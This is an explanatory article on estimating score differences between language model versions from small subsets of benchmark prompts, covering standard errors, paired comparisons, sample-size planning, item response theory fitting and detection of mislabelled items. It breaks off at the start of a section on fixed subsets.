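# Comparing language models with fewer test prompts: item response theory, representative subsets and control variates

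## Background: estimating the difference between two models from a sample of prompts

Developers measure a language model by running it on a collection of test prompts and averaging the scores. An item is a single prompt together with the rule that scores the answer. The full suite is the complete collection of items, and it may hold a few dozen long tasks or more than ten thousand short questions. After changing the model, its instructions or its reward signal in training, the developer wants to know how much the average score has changed. Rerunning the full suite gives that figure. Running a compact set, a small subset of the items, takes less compute and lets the developer estimate the change on the full suite.

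*tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports that evaluating one model on HELM, a broad suite of language tasks from 2022, took more than 4,000 GPU hours, or over $10,000 in API fees for a commercial model. Agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with files, commands and tools, are expensive today. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 prices for one pass by each of three frontier models over each of five agent suites. The cheapest pass, over 54 tasks, cost $64, and the most expensive, over 517 tasks, cost $2,270. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues to fix, the three models cost between $715 and $935. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks by nine models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that, after more runs were added, that collection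 had cost about $46,000 for 242 agent runs, or roughly $190 each. A company can afford one pass, but Shi and colleagues point out that a development cycle may involve dozens, and thirty passes over SWE-bench Verified at $800 each cost $24,000.

### Variance, bias and standard error

Suppose a suite has 5,000 items, each scored right or wrong. The old version of a model answers 70% of them correctly and the new version 73%. With the new version, 8% of the items go from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong.

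Suppose the developer draws 100 items at random and runs only the old version. The result will seldom be exactly 70%. How far it strays depends on the variance, the average squared distance of a score from its mean. For right/wrong scores with a share p correct, the variance of one item's score is p(1 − p), here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error:

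SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.21/100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

About 95% of random samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the developer should expect an estimate between 61% and 79%. Halving the width of that range takes four times as many items.

Bias is error in one direction that remains after averaging over many repeated draws. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 code repositories of very unequal size. Qiu simulated 40-task tests by picking a few repositories with equal probability, then picking tasks within them. This overrepresented small repositories, and the plain average came out 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks. Reweighting by difficulty removed most of the gap. A simple random draw from the whole suite has no such bias, but a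 method that picks items deliberately may accept a little bias to reduce variance. Studies of compact sets usually report the combined effect of bias and variance as the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the estimated and true full-suite scores in percentage points. For an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 4.6 points, the MAE is about 3.7.

Dividing by n assumes that items are independent, which is false for many suites because their items come in families. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treated each passage as one unit, the standard error of a real model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. By a formula from survey statistics, if a sample has m items from each family and items in the same family have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ.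 Qiu found a correlation of about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. The standard deviation of scores on a hundred problems was 2.65 points when the problems came from a hundred templates and 9.24 when they came from ten. For a typical system on SWE-bench Verified, the correlation within repositories was only about 0.04, so concentrating the sample in a few repositories increases the variance much less.

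### Noise from the items and noise from the answers

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can pass an item on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Miller writes the score on item i as s = x + ε. Here x is the average score the model would get on that item over many attempts, and ε is the luck of the one attempt. The variance of the average over n items then splits into two parts:

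Var(average) = [Var(x) + E(σ²)]/n,

where Var(x) reflects how much the items differ in difficulty for this model and E(σ²) is the average variance of ε, the randomness of the answers.

In Miller's worked example, the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. Randomness in the answers therefore accounts for two thirds of the total variance. Asking each question K times and averaging divides only E(σ²) by K. Two attempts cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. For a fixed number of runs, a new item is at least as good as a second attempt at an old one, because it reduces both parts of the variance. Repeats make most sense when the suite has run out of items or the compact set is already fixed. On multiple-choice tests that need no written reasoning, the evaluator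 can use the probability that the model gives to the correct option as the score, which removes the answer noise without repeated runs.

The balance between item noise and answer noise differs by test suite and by setting. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimated both for more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that answer noise usually exceeds item noise. For two training runs from the same starting point, tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the items was about a sixth of that from the answers. The balance also shifted with temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from the items at temperature 0.2 and from the answers at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

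Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove answer noise. On a true/false test with evenly spread success probabilities, this rounds each probability to 0 or 1, which eliminates the answer noise but triples the item variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. The developer also measures the model at a setting that users may never see. In practice, answers at zero temperature may still not be repeatable, because rounding errors can change a response depending on the hardware, the software or the batch of requests processed together, as Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse*.

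### The score on this suite, or behaviour on prompts of this kind

A developer who tests a model on a subset of prompts may want to estimate either the score the full suite would have given or how the model behaves on prompts of this kind in general, including those nobody wrote down. The correct standard error depends on which one is meant.

For the fixed suite, every item the developer runs leaves one fewer unknown, and running all of them leaves no sampling error. Drawing k of N items without replacement gives an average with variance

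σ² × (N − k)/[k(N − 1)],

where σ² is the variance of the scores across the whole suite. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, use this finite-suite factor as the base of their error analysis, and Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, likewise treat benchmarking as inference about a finite population. At 100 items out of 5,000 the factor hardly matters, since it lowers the variance by 2%. At 1,000 items it lowers the variance by 20%, and the standard error for the old version falls from 1.45 points to 1.30. The reduction is close to the share of the suite that the developer runs, so it matters most for small suites of expensive tasks.

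Miller treats the items as a sample from an infinite, unseen pool of questions. On that view, the finite population correction does not apply when estimating a model's general success rate, and even a score on the full suite has sampling error. The old version's 70% on all 5,000 items has a standard error of 0.65 points. If a developer ran 4,500 of the items, the standard error would be 0.22 points for the suite score and 0.68 points for the general success rate.

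Wang argues that the general success rate is nearly always the right target, and that a specific set of questions matters in itself only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. That is a fair description of what people want from a test, but the fixed-suite score has a practical advantage for designing a compact set because it can be observed. An evaluator can run the full suite once and measure the estimate's error, but can't observe the general success rate directly. Research on compact sets therefore mostly reports errors against the fixed-suite score, and a reader who cares about future prompts has to add the suite's own sampling error.

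Omitting the finite-suite terms when they apply also causes errors. Qiu used pilot data to predict how much the standard deviation would grow if 100 GSM-Symbolic problems came from ten templates instead of a hundred. The textbook formula, which omits these terms, predicted a factor of 2.77. Including them gave 3.49, close to the measured 3.52. The textbook prediction was too low because the hundred-template sample included a large share of the available templates, which made its estimate more precise than the formula assumes. Across the designs Qiu tested, omitting the terms gave errors of 13–21% on GSM-Symbolic and 25–35% on SWE-bench Verified.

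The finite-suite factor accounts only for the choice of items. If 0.10 of the old version's variance of 0.21 came from the randomness of its answers, the score from a complete rerun would still vary around the model's long-run average on the suite, with a standard error of 0.45 points. We therefore can't expect a compact set to reproduce a full-suite score more closely than a second full run would.

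### The variance of a difference

Now let the developer compare the two versions. Write A for the old one and B for the new one. If each version answers its own random sample of n items, the two sampling errors are independent and their variances add:

Var(difference, separate samples) = (σA² + σB²)/n.

In the example, σA² is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.210 and σB² is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197, so the variance per item is 0.407.

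If both versions answer the same items, the developer can subtract the scores item by item and average these paired differences. The variance becomes

Var(difference, same items) = (σA² + σB² − 2 Cov(A, B))/n,

where the covariance Cov(A, B) is positive when the two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Two versions of one model nearly always do. With right/wrong scores there are only four possible outcomes for an item, and the example fixes the share of each.

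| | New version wrong | New version right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version wrong | 22% | 8% (p01) | 30% |
| Old version right | 5% (p10) | 65% | 70% |
| Total | 27% | 73% | 100% |

The paired difference is +1 on the items that improve, −1 on those that get worse and 0 on the other 87%. Its mean is p01 − p10 = 0.03. Its square is 1 whenever the versions disagree, so the mean square is p01 + p10 = 0.13. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean:

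p01 + p10 − (p01 − p10)² = 0.13 − 0.0009 ≈ 0.129.

Kübler and colleagues derive the same expression for comparing a model with an optimised copy of itself. Calculating the variance from the covariance gives the same result. Cov(A, B) is 0.65 − 0.70 × 0.73 = 0.139, so the variance is 0.407 − 2 × 0.139 = 0.129. Pairing therefore reduces the variance from 0.407 to 0.129, less than a third of its unpaired value, without extra runs.

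Once the disagreement rate and the net difference are known, the overall difficulty of the items has no further effect on the precision of the estimate. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared compressed models, which use less memory and computation, with their originals. Counterintuitively, GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, needed far fewer items for a given precision than MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This is because the typical pair of models disagreed on 4.8% of GPQA items and 14.0% of MMLU items.

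Pairing cannot cancel the randomness in individual answers, because the two versions sample their answers independently. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model run twice on the same test will be right once and wrong once on a third of the items, on average. Some of the 13% in the running example may come from this randomness, and averaging several answers per item would reduce that part.

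### How many items the example needs

To plan a comparison the developer has to fix the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and two error rates. The significance level is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none, conventionally 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a true difference of size δ, conventionally 80%. With V for the variance per item, the number of items is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ² ≈ 7.85 × V/δ².

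For δ = 0.03, testing the two versions on separate samples (V = 0.407) requires about 3,550 items per version, or 7,100 runs in total. Testing both on the same items (V = 0.129) requires about 1,125 items, or 2,250 runs, but only 1,125 runs if the old version's results are already recorded. These figures ignore the finite-suite factor. If the developer only wants to know the difference on these 5,000 items and treats every recorded answer as fixed, the paired comparison needs about 920 items.

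In a similar case with continuous scores, a paired variance of 1/9 and the same 3-point difference, Miller calculates that 969 questions are needed. Miller's general formula separates item noise from answer noise, so a planner can also calculate how much repeated answers would help. On a test of 198 questions with noisy answers, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

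Many compact sets hold about 100 items. With that many items, the paired difference in the example has a standard error of 3.6 points, which is larger than the 3-point gain itself. The chance of a statistically significant result is about 13%, and the better version would score lower in roughly one draw in six. A plain random sample of 100 items can reveal a large drop in performance but is too small to settle a choice between two close versions.

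Of all 5,000 items, 400 improve and 250 get worse. Kübler and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, a method from 1947 that uses only these 650 disagreements and checks whether the split is consistent with improvements and deteriorations being equally likely. Here it is not, since 400 is almost six standard errors above an even split. A random set of 1,125 items would contain about 90 improvements and 56 deteriorations, which is usually enough to detect the difference.

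A developer who wants to show that a change did no harm needs to fix a margin in advance and test whether the true difference lies within it, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Under Singh's planning formula, this test requires about 2,000 paired items for a margin of ±2 points and a disagreement rate of 13%, and more if the true difference is not exactly zero.

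### How realistic the example is

The reduction in items from pairing depends on how alike the two versions are. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. The median disagreement rate was 12%, close to the example's 13%, and the middle half of the cases fell between 6.4% and 22.5%. Pairing cut the required number of items by a factor of 4.2 overall, and by 2.3 to 14.7 depending on the suite. Wang looked at pairs of models in general and gives a more modest rule of thumb, that on many suites the paired variance is about as large as the variance of one model's score. Under that rule, pairing halves the required number of items, to about 1,830 in the example.

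An ordinary version update can make a model better on many questions and worse on many others. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested two small open models and their successors on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with ten answers per question. A question counted as changed only if the shift exceeded what random answers would produce. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the average score rose by 1.6 points, while scores improved on 11.0% of the questions and got worse on 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the average rose by 2.8 points, with improvement on 15.3% of the questions and decline on 12.7%.

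Cacioli also compared the two Llama versions using a single answer per question at zero temperature, and their results differed on 329 of 1,997 items (16.5%). At that rate, detecting a difference of 1.6 points with the usual power would take about 5,000 items, two and a half times as many as the experiment had. The running example is thus fairly favourable, with a clear gain and moderate disagreement. Smaller gains take many more items to detect, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference.

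### Accurate scores and accurate comparisons

A random subset can be easier than the full suite by chance, so both versions score too high. If each gains 4 points, the developer sees 74% and 77% instead of 70% and 73%, but the difference is still 3 points. Ling and colleagues call the part of the error that all models share the common shift, and show that it grows with the correlation between the models.

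In the example, most of the error in each score is shared between the two versions. With 100 random items, the old version's score has a standard error of 4.6 points and the new version's 4.4. The average of the two scores, which carries the shared error, has a standard error of 4.1 points. If a correction removed the shared error completely, each score would have a standard error of only about 1.8 points. The difference between the versions would still have a standard error of 3.6 points, because the shared error had already cancelled in the subtraction.

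In *HoloCosm*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from source models, whose results on every item are already known. They compute how much easier or harder the chosen subset is than the full suite for these models on average, and correct each new model's score by that amount. This is a simple control variate, a correlated quantity with a known average that is used to correct a noisy estimate. Lin and colleagues note that every new model receives the same correction, so the gaps and ranking between models do not change. They therefore choose the items under a separate limit on how far the gaps between source models may shrink or reverse. A low mean absolute error (MAE) for single scores does not establish whether a compact set can tell two versions apart.

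The cancellation can also save money on scoring. If two versions give the identical response to a prompt, their scores on it cancel, so the response doesn't need to be graded. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) applied this to three updates of each of two small models. Beyond what ordinary caching saves, it removed 55.8% of the responses to be scored for one model and 90.1% for the other, without changing the estimated differences. The prompts still have to be run, and the paper's error bars hold only for its fixed set of prompts.

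The 4-point shift in the example cancelled out because it raised both versions' scores equally, but an easy subset can also lack the items on which the versions differ. If the developer picked only items that both versions answer correctly, both would score 100%, and the comparison would miss the 3-point gain and the 250 items that got worse. A subset used for comparison has to contain improved and worsened items in roughly the same proportions as the full suite, and matching the suite's average difficulty does not guarantee that.

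## Fitting an item response model to past results

A developer who has earlier models' results on the full suite can work out which items are easy, which are hard and which separate strong models from weak ones. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, describes each item with a curve showing the probability of a correct answer at each level of ability. The developer can use these curves to calculate how much an item's result would reduce uncertainty about a new model's ability.

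In 2016, Lalor, Wu and Yu proposed using IRT to measure the ability of language systems. In 2021, Vania, Htut and colleagues used it to find test suites that no longer separated current models, and Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues used it to study how reliable leaderboards are and which items are informative or wrongly annotated. Polo and colleagues, who recount this history, knew of no work before theirs that used IRT to estimate a language model's score on a full suite.

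### Collecting and cleaning the response matrix

The fit starts from a response matrix, a table of scores with one row per source model and one column per item. A developer can fill it from logs of earlier versions of its own model or from published results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks into a shared repository, though only some of the records include scores for individual items. Running the models takes far more compute than fitting the IRT model. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used about 280 GPU-hours to collect 568,900 answers from roughly a hundred models, and less than one CPU-hour to fit 159 IRT models to those answers.

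Rows are comparable only if the models answered under the same conditions. Batzner and colleagues cite two published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, which evaluators obtained with different testing software. When they reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, they found official records in which one model's answers were empty and had scored zero. An IRT fit would treat those zeros as evidence of low ability. They also found a benchmark on which the official run and the rerun had used different test items.

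An item that every source model passes, or that every one fails, gives no information about which model is stronger, so analysts usually leave it out of the fit. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, removed 1,685 such items, 8% of their collection. Most were items that every model got right, and many of those tested safety. Removing them makes behavioural regressions harder to detect, because a faulty new version may first fail on a prompt that every earlier model passed. The removed items also count towards the full-suite score, so the developer has to add them back when estimating it.

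### Item curves

The simplest IRT model is the one-parameter or Rasch model. It gives each language model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and sets the probability of a correct answer to

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of passing. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%.

The Rasch model fits the common habit of ranking models by their average score. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, set out the proof that if the number of correct answers contains everything the results reveal about ability, the item curves must have the Rasch form. All the curves are then equally steep, and real items seldom are. The two-parameter model therefore adds a discrimination a, which sets the steepness:

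P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

If an item has difficulty 0 and a = 1.5, a model of ability −1 passes with probability 18% and a model of ability 1 with probability 82%. If a = 0.5, the probabilities are 38% and 62%, so a single result separates the two models much less well. Some authors, including Takayama and Shimizu (2026) in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, multiply a by 1.702, so discriminations from different papers are not always on the same scale.

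Under the two-parameter model, the ability estimate depends on an average of the item scores weighted by each item's discrimination. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can therefore have different abilities. Takayama and Shimizu found this among thousands of models on MMLU's questions about government and politics. Models with similar average scores fell into separate bands of ability, and one band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral. A developer should therefore not report a gain in ability as a gain in the suite score.

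The ability scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and changing the discriminations can offset any stretching of the scale. Analysts usually set the mean ability of the source models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 0 then means only that a model is average among these source models.

On a multiple-choice test even a very weak model gets some items right by chance. A guessing parameter c raises the bottom of the curve:

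P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

With four options, c is about 0.25, so a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes with probability 62.5%. A four-parameter version also lowers the top of the curve to a ceiling d, for items that even the best models sometimes miss.

One number per model is a strong simplification for a suite that mixes law, algebra and code. The multidimensional model gives each model a list of abilities and each item a list of loadings α, one for each ability. Polo and colleagues use the form

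P = 1/(1 + e^(−(α₁θ₁ + … + α_dθ_d) + β)),

where β sets the overall difficulty. With one dimension, α is the discrimination and β equals a × b. Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. The sum is less suitable for a task that needs two skills at once, such as reading a contract in Finnish.

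### How much an item reveals about ability

Suppose a model of ability θ answers one item, and let x be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log-likelihood of the result, the logarithm of the probability that the curve gives it, is

x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P).

Under the two-parameter model, P rises with ability at the rate aP(1 − P). Differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to θ and simplifying leaves a(x − P), the discrimination times the gap between the actual and the expected result. Fisher information is the variance of this quantity. Since x has variance P(1 − P), the information is

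I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

An item's Fisher information is largest when the model has a 50% chance of passing, and it grows with the square of the item's discrimination. The table gives the values for three items.

| Item | P at ability 0 | Information at ability 0 | Information at ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep curve, average difficulty (a = 1.5, b = 0) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Flat curve, average difficulty (a = 0.5, b = 0) | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
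| Steep curve, very hard (a = 1.5, b = 3) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

If the answers are independent given the ability, the items' information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about one over the square root of the total. At ability 0, twenty steep items of average difficulty give a total of 20 × 0.5625 = 11.25 and a standard error of about 0.30. A developer would need 180 of the flat items or about 460 of the very hard ones to match that precision. At ability 3 the very hard item is the best of the three, so a set of items that suits one generation of models may be nearly useless for a much stronger one.

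Guessing lowers an item's information because a correct answer may be luck. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for a curve with a guessing floor and a ceiling. For the steep item of average difficulty, a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly cuts the information at ability 0 from 0.56 to 0.34.

How much an ability error of 0.30 changes the estimated score depends on the rest of the suite. If every item were steep and of average difficulty, the error would amount to 11 percentage points, the same as the standard error of a plain average over 20 such items, and IRT would have gained nothing. If the suite instead contains the three kinds of item in equal parts, its average score changes more slowly with ability. The same ability error then amounts to about 5 points, while a plain average over 20 random items would have a standard error of nearly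 11. This gain comes from running only the most informative items, and it requires the curves of the omitted items to be accurate.

### Estimating abilities and item parameters

With 100 source models and a suite of 5,000 items, the two-parameter model has 100 abilities and 10,000 item parameters to estimate from 500,000 scores. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values that make the observed scores most probable. Takayama and Shimizu do this by alternating between two easier problems. They first hold the items fixed and estimate each model's ability. Then they hold the abilities fixed and estimate each item's curve, which is a logistic regression with ability as the predictor. They restore the scale after each round and repeat until the values stop changing. Because the formula multiplies ability by discrimination, the procedure can converge to a solution that is not the best one.

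Plain maximum likelihood can give infinite estimates. This happens to a model's ability if it passes every item, and to an item's discrimination if all models above a certain level pass it and all below fail. Maximum a posteriori estimation avoids this by adding a prior, a distribution of plausible values. With a standard normal prior on ability, the analyst maximises the log-likelihood minus θ²/2 for each model, with similar penalties for the item parameters. This prior adds 1 unit of information about ability. Twenty good items provide 11.25 units, so the prior then has little effect, but after only two such items (1.125 units) it would pull the estimate almost halfway back to the average.

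Variational inference estimates a distribution for each unknown instead of a single value. The analyst chooses a simple form q, usually a normal distribution for each unknown, and adjusts its centres and widths to maximise

E_q[log-likelihood] − KL(q ‖ prior),

where the second term measures how far q has moved from the prior. Polo and colleagues also learn the centre and spread of the priors from the data, and use the means of the fitted distributions as the final values. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) gives a reason for preferring this to joint maximum likelihood. Every additional source model brings another unknown ability, so the item estimates need not converge on the true values however many models the analyst adds.

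Comparisons on real data have not shown one fitting method to be best. In *The Masked Advantage* (2026), maximum likelihood predicted held-out answers as well as or slightly better than sampling from the full posterior distribution, with much less computation. Zhou and colleagues tried four standard methods on 12 models and 41,871 items, and each predicted 71% to 72% of held-out results correctly. A version that used neural networks to produce the parameters reached 80%.

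After fitting the item curves, the developer runs the new model being assessed (the target model) on the compact set only. The developer then holds the curves fixed and estimates the model's ability with a small logistic regression, which takes almost no time.

### Choosing the number of dimensions and checking the fit

Adding dimensions nearly always improves the fit to the data used to estimate the model, so researchers choose how many to use by testing on held-out results. Polo and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10 and 15 dimensions and kept the number that predicted best. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) also compared different numbers of dimensions, using five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the data in turn. It chose five, partly because five dimensions were easier to interpret.

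A single dimension describes some MMLU subjects better than others. Takayama and Shimizu fitted each subject separately and measured how much of the variation between models one component explained. In high school psychology, it accounted for 64% of the variance and was almost 13 times as large as the next component. In abstract algebra, it accounted for 26% and was 1.7 times as large as the next. In high school mathematics, 121 of 270 items had a discrimination of zero, so ability did not help predict the results on those items.

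Land and Bikel checked their fit by hiding a random tenth of the scores and predicting them. The fit's log-loss, the average of −log(probability given to the actual result), was 0.271, where lower is better. A predictor that used only each item's pass rate had a log-loss of 0.339, so knowing the model's ability helped appreciably. This test covers only gaps in the records of models already in the fit. A more relevant test for a compact set would be to hide most of each test model's results, estimate its ability from the rest and predict the hidden results.

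### Graded scores

Many items have scores between right and wrong, such as partial marks from a rubric or the probability that a model assigns to the correct option. In 2024 Polo and colleagues converted these scores to 0 or 1, choosing a cut-off for each part of the suite that kept the total about the same. The conversion discards detail that a comparison of versions may need. With a cut-off of 0.5, an improvement from 0.6 to 0.9 disappears, while one from 0.45 to 0.55 counts as a change from failure to success.

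Takayama and Shimizu keep the graded score q and let the curve stand for its expected value μ. For each score they minimise

−[q log μ + (1 − q) log(1 − μ)],

which is the ordinary negative log-likelihood when q is 0 or 1. Right/wrong results and fractional ones can therefore enter the same fit. In their simulations with 100 items, fractional scores were less noisy than right/wrong ones. Adding 50 models with fractional scores to 100 models with right/wrong scores improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 further right/wrong models. The reverse mixture could do harm: adding a few right/wrong models to 100 fractional ones made the item estimates worse at first, because the fit gave the noisier scores equal weight.

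*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a much larger advantage for probability scores. In a simulation of the Rasch model, probability scores from two source models were enough to recover the difficulties, while right/wrong scores required 64 or more models. But the simulated probabilities lay almost exactly on the Rasch curves, with a noise of only 0.01, and real probabilities fit less closely. In *The Masked Advantage*, right/wrong scores predicted held-out results better than option probabilities did, probably because the probabilities were noisy and poorly calibrated.

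The two formats can also give different estimates of a model's ability. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 scores 0.6 if the format records probabilities and 1 if it records right or wrong. Takayama and Shimizu had both kinds of record for 22 models, and the right/wrong results tended to give higher ability estimates. A developer who uses different formats for different versions of a model could mistake this difference for progress.

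### Too few source models and too many copies

The information formula also applies to estimating items, since each model's result adds information about the item. Suppose a steep item's discrimination is already known (a = 1.5) and every source model's ability equals the item's difficulty. Twelve models would then estimate that difficulty with a standard error of 0.38, and a hundred models with 0.13. Actual errors are larger because source models vary more in ability and the discrimination must also be estimated. Zhou and colleagues refitted their items on random subsets of the suite and got similar parameters, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95. However, every refit used the same 12 models, so the agreement does not show how the parameters would change with different models.

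In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four estimation methods on simulated response matrices across 18,000 conditions. They took the item parameters and ability distributions for the simulations from six language-model benchmarks. The classical methods could become infeasible on large suites. The methods that could handle large suites could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few source models or when the models' abilities were far from normally distributed, for example when they formed clusters.

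A long list of source models may contain few independent ones. The 1,000 leaderboard models in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* included only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of base family and size. The paper regards this redundancy as harmless for the item parameters, which seems too generous because the usual standard errors assume independent models, and fine-tuned copies of one base model largely repeat its particular strengths and gaps. Land and Bikel selected 114 models whose right/wrong records all had pairwise correlations below 0.8, but still warn that these amount to fewer than 114 independent models.

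This is a problem for a developer whose only source models are past versions of one product. Their resemblance to the target model is useful, but their abilities may be too similar to establish the item curves. Adding outside models widens the range of abilities, though their failures may follow a different pattern.

### Items with wrong answer keys

If an item's answer key is wrong, strong models lose the point more often than weak ones, and the item's curve falls with ability. An unrestricted two-parameter fit gives the item a negative discrimination, and a fit that allows only positive values pushes the discrimination towards zero. Because the information formula squares the discrimination, an item with a = −1.5 appears as valuable as one with a = 1.5. A developer who selects items by information without checking the sign will favour items with wrong answer keys.

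A quick way to find suspicious items is to correlate each item's results with the models' total scores. Under the Rasch model, this correlation has to be positive. Truong and colleagues used it and two related measures to flag items on nine benchmarks, and experts found evident flaws in up to 84% of the flagged items. A sound item can also have a negative correlation if the suite measures several abilities and models that are better at one tend to be worse at another, so an expert still has to read the item.

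Land and Bikel's larger audit covers 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. They first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which better models clearly did better. Holding these abilities fixed, they fitted each item's curve twice, once with the ceiling d forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. If the second curve fitted the results better, stronger models were less likely to give the official answer, and they listed the item as suspect.

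The list contained 874 items, about 5% of those fitted. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those where the right answer was a matter of taste, 95% were mislabelled. Across the whole list, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of items not on the list. Ranking items by low discrimination in an ordinary two-parameter fit did nearly as well on the first 100 items (95% against 98%) but much worse on the first 200 (72.5%). Using fewer models also reduced accuracy. When 57 models were used, 97% of the top 100 items were mislabelled, compared with 85% for 15 models and 71% for seven.

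These percentages depend on the judgement of GPT-5.4, which weighed other models' arguments for and against each label because 20,000 items were too many to review by hand. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but removing it from the fit left the ranking almost unchanged. This process could still have missed errors that all strong models share. The method also flagged six questions from GPQA, whose keys Land and Bikel treat as correct. On these, weak models seem to guess at random while strong ones agree on a plausible wrong answer, and the scores alone are not enough to tell this from a bad key. After review, the developer should remove confirmed errors from both the full suite and the compact set, so that they measure the same thing.

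### Items that stay correlated

Adding up information assumes that once ability is accounted for, passing one item reveals nothing more about passing another. Questions about the same passage break this assumption. The leftover part of each result, x − P, is called the residual. If n items each carry information I and the residuals of any two have an average correlation ρ, the total information is about

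nI/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

instead of nI. The denominator is the same factor by which families of related items inflate the variance of an average. As n grows, the total approaches I/ρ, so no number of items can give more than 1/ρ independent ones would.

For the twenty steep items of average difficulty, a correlation of 0.2 would raise the standard error of ability from 0.30 to 0.65. Correlations that high are rare in the suites researchers have checked. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found correlations above 0.2 after adjustment in about 1% of item pairs in HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and 0.2% of pairs in GSM8K, a school mathematics suite. The average residual correlations were 0.004 and 0.002, respectively. The paper concludes that independence holds reasonably well, which is fair for short tests, but the effect of small correlations grows with the number of items. At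 an average correlation of 0.004, a hundred items give about as much information as 72 independent ones, and a thousand give about as much as 200.

A 2026 measurement on Omni-MATH, a suite of competition mathematics problems, tracked this slowdown directly, using about 70 models and 1,000 problems. The information grew with the number of problems much as the formula predicts, with ρ at about 0.0008. At that value, 1,000 problems provide as much information as about 560 independent ones, and the ceiling is about 1,260. Calculating ρ from the residuals instead gave 0.0019, or 0.0013 with more weight on pairs of more informative items, which lowers the ceiling to roughly 520 or 750. The exact ceiling is uncertain because the formula treats all items as equally informative and the measurement used correlations across different models as a proxy for the uncertainty about a single model. But for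 a compact set of 100 items, even the highest estimate of ρ implies a loss of only about 16% of the information.

A developer cannot estimate ρ reliably from a compact set. Random subsets of 50 Omni-MATH problems gave 0.0029 with a standard deviation of 0.0030, and reducing the standard deviation to 0.00025 took 800 problems. Estimating ability from the same items also pushes the correlation between their residuals slightly below zero. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) left each tested pair out of the ability estimate and found that errors in that estimate push the correlation above zero. The paper therefore compares the observed correlations with those in data simulated from the fitted model, where the items are independent by construction.

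When the developer compares two versions of one model, the residuals they share cancel in the paired difference, and only the correlation between changes on different items remains. If an update breaks the handling of one answer format, all the items in that format get worse together, so running twenty of them gives little more information than running a few.

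## Choosing a fixed subset of items

A developer chooses a fixed subset once and runs every later version of the model on it. The old version's answers are saved, so each comparison is paired and requires running only the new version. However, an unlucky choice affects every later comparison, because each test leaves out the same items.

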